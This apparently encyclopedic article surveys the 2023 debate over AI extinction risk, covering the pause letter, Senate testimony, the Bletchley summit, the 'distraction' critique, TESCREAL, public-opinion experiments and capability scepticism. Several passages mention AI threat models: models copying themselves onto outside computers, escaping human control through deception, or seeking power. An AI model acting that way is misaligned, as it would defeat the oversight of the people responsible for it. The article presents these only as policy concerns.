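# Opposition to the 2023 surge of concern about AI extinction risk

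## What the opponents were responding to in 2023

In 2023 the possibility that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, previously discussed mainly in philosophy seminars and a few research institutes, became a subject of open letters, legislative hearings and government orders. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Several well-known AI researchers and company heads then said publicly that the technology might lead to catastrophe. Others, some just as eminent, objected to the warnings, the laws that might follow, or the motives of the people giving the warnings.

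The dispute concerns extinction risk and present harms. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills all people or permanently ends human control of the future. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and disinformation.

Five events between March and November gave the opponents most of what they argued against.

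| Date in 2023 | Event | What the people behind it asked for or did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | Asked AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 16 May | Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee | Proposed a government agency to license the most capable models |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety | Asked the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war |
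| 30 October | President Biden's executive order on AI | Told federal agencies to write safety guidelines and made developers of the largest models report to the government |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Produced a joint declaration by 28 countries and the European Union on the risks of the most advanced models |

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the most drastic of the five proposals. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted every leading developer to join a six-month pause that outsiders could verify. If the companies would not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed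 them. The institute also requested a longer list of measures, much of it fairly ordinary regulation: authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The letter's questions covered both near and distant worries: whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and take over even the fulfilling jobs, and then whether people should build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them. The first work in its notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Bender and Gebru were soon among the best-known critics of extinction warnings.

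Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who pioneered methods behind current AI, signed on 29 March, a week after the date printed on the letter, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The number of signatures later passed 31,000. Some readers had taken the proposal for a general ban. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

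Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a different proposal at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law on 16 May (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for two or three concrete reforms, and Altman gave three. The first was a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The second was a set of safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass these tests before release. The third was a requirement for audits by independent experts, so that nobody had to rely only on the word of the company or the agency.

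Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for requiring a licence should be. Altman answered that the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a limit that could be raised or lowered as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate, and gave as examples a model that can manipulate what people do or believe and a model that could help create novel biological agents. He did not want the law to hold back small companies, individual researchers or the open-source community, whose models would fall below the threshold. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time.

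The other two witnesses disagreed about creating a new agency. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the methods behind current AI, asked for one that could recall products, and for a safety review before wide release, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though under questioning by Senator Lindsey Graham she agreed that some tools might need a licence. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without permission. According to a note the law firm Pillsbury wrote for its clients, he was one of several senators from both parties who backed a federal AI agency that day.

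Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar proposal soon afterwards. Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

The word extinction reached the headlines two weeks after the 2023 hearing, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to make the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not include a way to reduce the risk, so people who disagreed about pauses and licences could all sign it. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of three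 leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of publication, put the number of signatories at more than 350 and quoted Bender's reply that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from their own practices. The centre had, however, written in its press release that it was crucial to deal with the harms people already felt.

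By the autumn, governments were acting. President Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with eight principles. The first concerns security testing, but most of the others cover matters such as competition, workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government, but they did not need a licence or anyone's permission to go ahead. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

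Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened its summit at Bletchley Park. Its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the summit's scope to misuse, such as an attacker using new AI capabilities for a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias and mass automation, but it left them to other international bodies and to each country's own process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported objections to this choice weeks before the event.

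The delegations, including those of the United States and China, agreed on a text somewhat broader than the agenda. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledges risks in housing, employment, health and justice, then describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Neither the declaration nor the pause letter uses the word "extinction". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, discussed safety testing with ten companies, which are listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They included Meta and the French firm Mistral AI, both of which let the public download models. Ministers told the UK Parliament of two lasting results: an AI Safety Institute to test models, and an international report on the state of the science, led by Bengio.

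### The terms of the argument

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The British government used the word in about this sense. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, instead defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included a model that lets a non-expert design a biological weapon and a model that escapes human control by deception. The paper's 24 contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. They did not think that any model then in use had such abilities, and they conceded that their definition was too loose to write into law. The two usages are easy to confuse, but a harmless model can be a frontier model only in the first sense.

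These examples also show that many risks fall between extinction and present harms. A biological attack carried out with the help of AI could kill a great many people without ending the species, and governments in 2023 wrote mostly about catastrophes of that size. Disinformation was both a present harm and a future one, because people were already complaining about it and Anderljung and colleagues listed a much more persuasive form of it among the dangers of future models.

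In this debate, licensing means requiring developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. It goes further than registration, which only requires developers to tell the government what they are doing, and further than an audit, in which somebody checks the work. A former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, writing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), called a licence first of all "an act of exclusion", since the law bars everyone who lacks one. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one option among several. In software, a licence is also the set of terms on which an author lets others use a program, so someone can publish a model under an open licence and oppose licensing without contradiction.

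The simplest way for lawmakers to impose legal duties on only the largest models is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Biden's order set the general threshold for reports at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Altman preferred a test based on capabilities, because the amount of arithmetic used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do.

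A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models open source, although strictly that term also requires the code and information about the training data. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw those copies as it could shut down its own service, and much of the dispute over open models is about this.

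Effective altruism (EA), a movement linked to the people behind the warnings, aims to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Its members first focused largely on global poverty and health, and some of its funders later made AI extinction risk a priority. The main one was Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

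Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, because many more people may live then than are alive today. On this view, the harm of extinction goes beyond the deaths of everyone now living, because it would also prevent all later generations. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but by no means all. A person can also be neither and still fear extinction from AI for the sake of people already alive.

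### Who objected

Ethics scholars, including Bender and Gebru, studied how existing AI systems affected workers and minorities, and complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from those effects. Capability sceptics, most prominently Yann LeCun of Meta, doubted that current methods could produce the abilities that extinction scenarios assume. Open-source advocates, who included developers, academics and companies, feared that licensing would make it impossible to publish strong models. Investors, especially venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, saw the safety proposals as a threat to new companies and an advantage for established ones. Accelerationists, who had gathered online since 2022 under the name effective accelerationism (e/acc), held that technological progress, especially in AI, should go as fast as possible. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, unions and rights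 groups protested that people already affected by AI had too little say in it.

These groups disagreed about regulation, and the positions of some were further from each other than from that of the pause letter. Ethics scholars and unions generally wanted more law for systems already in use, while accelerationists and many investors wanted as little law as possible. Open-source advocates objected mainly to rules on building and releasing models, and a number of them would accept rules on how people use a model after its release. Among the sceptics, Marcus asked the Senate for a new agency, while LeCun argued against regulating research and development at all. The former communications chairman who wrote for Brookings rejected licences because he thought they would enrich the incumbents, but in the same essay he called for a dedicated federal agency with enforceable standards for every provider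 of AI.

Several people belonged to more than one group. Bender was an ethics scholar and also a capability sceptic, since she denied that language models understand anything. LeCun was a sceptic and one of the most vocal advocates of open models, and he worked at a company whose strategy depended on releasing them. Andreessen invested in technology companies and wrote as an accelerationist.

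## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

On 31 March 2023, days after the pause letter appeared, DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded, published a reply by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the first work cited in the letter's notes. They argued that AI was already doing harm through the decisions of the people and companies that deployed it, and that a letter about imagined "powerful digital minds" distracted the public from that harm.

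The citation helps explain why the reply was so sharp. The Future of Life Institute had cited their paper as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. But in the paper, the four had described a language model as a system that strings words together from patterns in its training text, with no access to what the words mean, and had warned that fluent output leads readers to imagine a mind behind it. The institute was using their work to support a view of AI they had tried to dispel. They agreed with the letter's request for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed that request.

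The harms on their own list were the exploitation of workers and theft of data to make products that enrich a few companies, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They wanted the law to make companies label synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters, and thought that academics who depended on Silicon Valley money should not either. They asked for a say for immigrants under automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering model outputs, artists, and gig workers.

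### The steps of the argument

The four did not set their argument out formally. Written as steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Public attention, research money and political will are limited, so a worry that gains more of them leaves less for others.
2. Warnings of extinction gain a great deal, because they are dramatic and because famous scientists and executives give them.
3. The warnings describe AI as an agent with aims of its own, which hides the companies that build and sell it and that should answer for the damage.
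4. Governments therefore do less about present harms, and more people suffer from them.

Other critics objected mainly that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. They compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) already thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing problems.

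Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews in the popular media. In their version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, and leads companies to talk about future risks and legislators to propose bills about future systems. They then examined whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it distracts people from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk, since it both attracted investors and frightened people. They judged the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.

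Their reconstruction leaves out the point about agency, which was central for the four scholars and would matter even if attention were unlimited. If a newspaper reports that "an AI" turned down a job applicant, readers may not ask which firm sold the software and which employer bought it. A fairly strong reply is that the institute addressed its letter to the companies and asked for liability for harm that AI causes, so it hardly concealed who was responsible. A person can believe that a future system might act against its makers' wishes and still hold the makers responsible.

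The remaining claim is psychological, that talk of machine minds makes people less inclined to blame the builders. There is little evidence for or against it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, warns that organisations may overstate the independence of their systems and obscure the human decisions behind them. But according to the review, researchers have yet to establish what part such language plays in drawing concern away from present harms.

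### The critique of the ideas behind the warnings

In their statement the four also called longtermism a "dangerous ideology". They associated the Future of Life Institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans who settle space and create trillions of digital people. Gebru developed this criticism with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, in an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it.

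TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings. Extropians were an optimistic group of transhumanists that formed in the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI to cause an abrupt break in history. Cosmists look forward to minds, human or artificial, spreading through the universe. Rationalists are an online community that practises clear reasoning and has long discussed AI risk. The remaining letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

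Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Part of the evidence is that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety that builds on their work, summarises their further argument that the newer movements adopted the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and applied them to the wish for an artificial mind more intelligent and rational than any person. On this account, the movements also share a belief in two possible futures, utopia or apocalypse, and fear of apocalypse makes their members want to be the first to build AGI.

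Torres writes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI "boosters and doomers" share origins in the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, and has argued that accelerationists and effective altruists hold nearly identical visions of the future. Both groups expect AGI to determine whether humanity gets an immense and wonderful future, and they disagree mainly about how fast to develop it. Gebru and Torres therefore argue that the public quarrel between the two groups leaves out the many people who never wanted anyone to build AGI.

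Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that AI safety researchers find the charge of a corrupt ideology unfair, and that some people outside the field also think it conflates distinct ideas. Critics of the charge say the case for preventing an AI catastrophe does not depend on what else its supporters believe. This seems logically right, since the history of transhumanism does not settle whether people can control a very capable machine.

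Shared intellectual ancestry also predicts little about which policies people support. The bundle includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Rationalist who wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are writing about the goal both men take for granted. According to a digest of the paper by the organisation Globaia, they also acknowledge that not everyone they associate with these movements accepts all of the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know of the connection. The genealogy is therefore more useful for explaining why wealthy people fund AGI and research on its dangers than why a given computer scientist signed the pause letter.

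One of the paper's arguments does not depend on the genealogy. Engineers normally make a product safe by testing it for a stated use. According to the paper, nobody can do this for AGI because its uses are undefined. Jaiswal (2025) gives this objection prominence in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Tests for particular dangerous abilities, such as those Altman proposed to the Senate, would fill part of the gap, but they can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

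### What the letter's signatories worried about

One way to check whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns is to ask the people who signed the pause letter. In spring 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They wrote their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), for a course, without peer review, and acknowledged that the sample was small and biased. Those who answered may differ from those who did not.

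A large majority of respondents did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he disagreed with almost every line but signed anyway. He wanted people to deal with what he called "the clear and present danger". The respondents talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the pay and treatment of outsourced content moderators. The statement by Gebru and her colleagues included a very similar complaint.

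These interviews are evidence that a person can sign a warning about extinction and still care about present harms. They also lend some support to the ethics scholars, because people with mostly present concerns had signed a text that became famous for its questions about nonhuman minds, and journalists wrote far more about Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, than about Winfield's moderators. Gebru and her co-authors had said in their statement that they were dismayed by how many computing professionals signed.

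### Effects on the public

The best evidence on public opinion comes from three survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

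Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about extinction risks, another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

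| Estimated effect of reading extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | not measured separately | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (scale 1–5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | not measured separately | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (scale 1–10) | not measured | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
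| Impact of immediate harms (scale 1–10) | not measured | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so the P values in the table include a correction for the number of hypotheses. By the usual standard of 0.05, extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. The only other significant result in the table is the increase for immediate harms in the first study, which goes against the distraction hypothesis.

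The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the only result in the direction the ethics scholars predicted, and it narrowly misses the standard. The third study was larger and had participants rate every statement in each category, where earlier participants had rated one, and it showed no such drop. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones with or without the headlines.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about scarcity, because a participant can rate two dangers highly, while an editor who runs one story on the front page has to move another. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from following months of coverage. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, which are closer to a real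 choice, but the figures in their main text cover only the ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the result more cautiously than in the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Campaigners have found that extinction does not hold the public's interest very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, wrote that messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper is a preprint and they were looking for effective messages, but they had little reason to underrate a theme that would have helped them campaign.

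News coverage shows a similar order of priorities. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to summarise 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles. Of six risk categories, societal risks were the most common and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

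So extinction did not dominate the news. But Allaham and colleagues compared coverage by region and by outlets' political leanings, not by month, so their results cannot show whether present harms received a smaller share of coverage in the spring of 2023. An outlet's politics may affect its coverage of some present harms more than others. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the share of US articles about discrimination and toxic content varied with the outlet's leaning, while misinformation made up about a fifth of coverage on both left and right.

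### Effects on legislators

None of these studies measured what governments did, and the ethics scholars were complaining about governments at least as much as about public opinion. A minister can fund an institute for extreme risks while most voters worry about their jobs. The review of research on anthropomorphism makes the same distinction. It accepts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals, but treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

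Critics could point to the British government, which put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models and then gave bias and misinformation only a secondary place at the Bletchley Park summit. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* in July 2023 that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. That autumn, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who study the social effects of AI, complained to Politico about the direction of debate in Washington. Wang (2024) wrote in *Contesting AI Safety* that the meaning of "safety" had changed. The word had covered discrimination and bias in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and Wang thought that policy had turned increasingly to safety since ChatGPT without agreement on what it meant.

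Vice President Kamala Harris mentioned present harms on 1 November 2023, when she asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, acknowledged this in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. But Chen objected that Harris's speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

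Swoboda and colleagues gave counterexamples. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the largest models. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also compared the Bletchley summit to climate summits, which concentrate on warming and leave habitat loss to other meetings. The comparison is a fair defence of the summit's agenda, but not of the £100 million, which was a national budget decision.

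Both sides have argued from examples. A proper test would count bills, hearings, staff and money for each kind of risk before and after the spring of 2023, and then estimate what would have happened without the warnings. That estimate is hard to make because ChatGPT also made politicians more interested in AI of every kind. Attention to present harms could grow and still shrink as a share of all attention to AI. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states later passed laws on present harms, but this does not show whether they would have passed more of them, or passed them sooner, without the warnings.

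### Addressing both kinds of risk

Huw Price, the philosopher who replied to the *Nature* editorial, saw no reason to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms. In managing risk, he argued, the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He roughly estimated that commercial aviation has one serious accident for every ten million flights, and he offered that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk of extinction that people should tolerate from AI. Those who want to set the danger aside therefore need a far stronger case than those who want to study it, and he thought the editors could not have assembled the expertise to make one.

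One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that under this rule a frightening enough story could justify any expense, however improbable the story. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but the ethics scholars doubt those estimates. His rule also gives no way to decide how much attention a small risk should get when other people are already being harmed. Price accepted that money and time are limited, and recommended joint work on both kinds of risk because decisions about AI today will constrain what people can do later.

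The two sides agree on a good deal. Bristow and colleagues found that both blame weak accountability and competition between companies, distrust the companies' promises, want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. Gebru and her co-authors and the Future of Life Institute both called for watermarks and for developers to be held accountable for harm. A rule requiring companies to document and test their models could expose both bias in a hiring tool and a dangerous ability in a later model.

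Some measures against present harms would do little to reduce extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly unsympathetic to the distraction argument, give the example of cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data, which may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but useless against a system that escapes control. Better pay for data workers would also help them whether or not anyone ever builds AGI, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

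The most prominent attempt to join the two agendas was *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), by Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They argued that AI safety's prevailing technical research agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. That approach means studying a model together with the people who use it, the firms that profit from it and the institutions that are supposed to control it. For instance, a company might train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and still sell it to an employer who uses it to dismiss people without a hearing.

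Other scholars took up the idea. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on Lazar and Nelson and finds considerable overlap in what the different groups want from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, defends defining the field as all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as much as work on loss of control. It calls for judging each effort on its merits.

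Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, objected to the wider meaning. He told Semafor that preventing the end of civilisation and adjusting who appears in generated pictures were obviously different things, and he suspected that people who cared about diversity gained from the confusion. His example is trivial, and a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match would be harder to dismiss, but the two kinds of work do require different skills and evidence.

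A common name would not remove the disagreement about probability either, which Bristow and colleagues consider one of the causes of the quarrel. Many safety researchers expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Many ethics scholars think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. On that view, spending even a modest share of the research budget on preventing it takes money from people whom AI is already harming.

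## Doubts that AI could become dangerous in the way claimed

In 2023, critics who thought the chance of extinction was negligible defended that view with four separate claims about AI. People often conflated these claims, although anyone can accept one and reject the rest.

| Claim | Who argued for it | What could still happen if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Language models do not understand what they write | Bender | A system without understanding could still take harmful actions |
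| Scaling up language models will not produce human-level ability | LeCun, Marcus, Melanie Mitchell | Another method could produce it |
| Capable systems would not seek power | LeCun, Mitchell | People could use such systems to do great harm |
| Society adopts AI slowly enough to adapt | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Harm could begin inside a developer's own laboratory |

Marcus doubted current methods as much as anyone but still signed the pause letter. He worried about the harm unreliable systems would do once companies had deployed them widely, a concern that does not depend on machines becoming very intelligent.

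### The Munk Debate

Two of the sceptics debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023) before a large audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Tegmark spoke for the motion. LeCun spoke against it with Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies analogy and complex systems.

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, listed each speaker's position. He called himself heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, so the list is more useful than his verdict on the arguments. Tegmark put the risk above 10 per cent. Bengio had long thought superhuman AI was far off, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had persuaded him that it was possible within 5 to 20 years.

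LeCun agreed that superhuman AI was possible, though he thought important elements were still missing. He expected people to keep it under control, because they would not build unsafe AI and because intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. If criminals used AI, he expected defenders to have better AI. He thought the danger was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell did not expect superhuman AI in the foreseeable future. She said that AI had no will of its own, and that a superintelligent system would be clever enough to know what people really wanted. She also argued that talk of extinction risk took attention away from present risks.

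Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers held the second vote by email. The first count was 61 per cent for and 39 per cent against, and a later count was 64 to 36. The opponents won by the usual rule of such debates because their share had grown, though nearly two thirds of those who voted still supported the motion. Munk Debates (2023) put the shift at 3 per cent and Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put it at 4, a difference probably due to rounding. It is unknown how many people answered the email, so a shift this small may mean nothing.

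### Scaling and human-level ability

A week before the Toronto debate, LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. At the debate, according to a reader who commented on von Wendt's account, he predicted that large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, would soon be obsolete.

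That has not happened. In late 2026 the strongest systems still had language models at their core, and they had passed tests that earlier ones failed badly. The ARC puzzles are a good example because their inventor, François Chollet, shared LeCun's doubts about scaling. He designed them so that a machine would have to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples instead of relying on memorised text. By 2026 the best models solved about 98 per cent of the original set. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. People can solve all of its interactive environments, but the best model at the time scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, had reached 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard supporting software. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that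 used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, so some of the higher score comes from engineering around the model.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) METR gave GPT-4 about three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because its test tasks are too short.

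The tasks are also mostly software work that a computer can grade, and a 50% success rate is far below what an employer would accept from a person. Narayanan, Kapoor and others address this second weakness in a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026). They ask developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, which now looks wrong for many tasks done at a computer. LeCun's claim is harder to judge. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They have also given models tools and more computation for each answer. LeCun can fairly say that predicting text at a larger scale was not enough, but his critics can reply that developers still build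 on the language model, which he had expected something else to replace.

Yann LeCun still doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling them "not a viable path". By then he had left Meta to found a company working on a different design, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra amounted to AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that it did. Even if both men are right about human-level intelligence, existing systems are not necessarily safe.

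### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Part of the alarm in 2023 came from a finding that larger models gained some skills abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous skills emerge this way, developers may get no warning.

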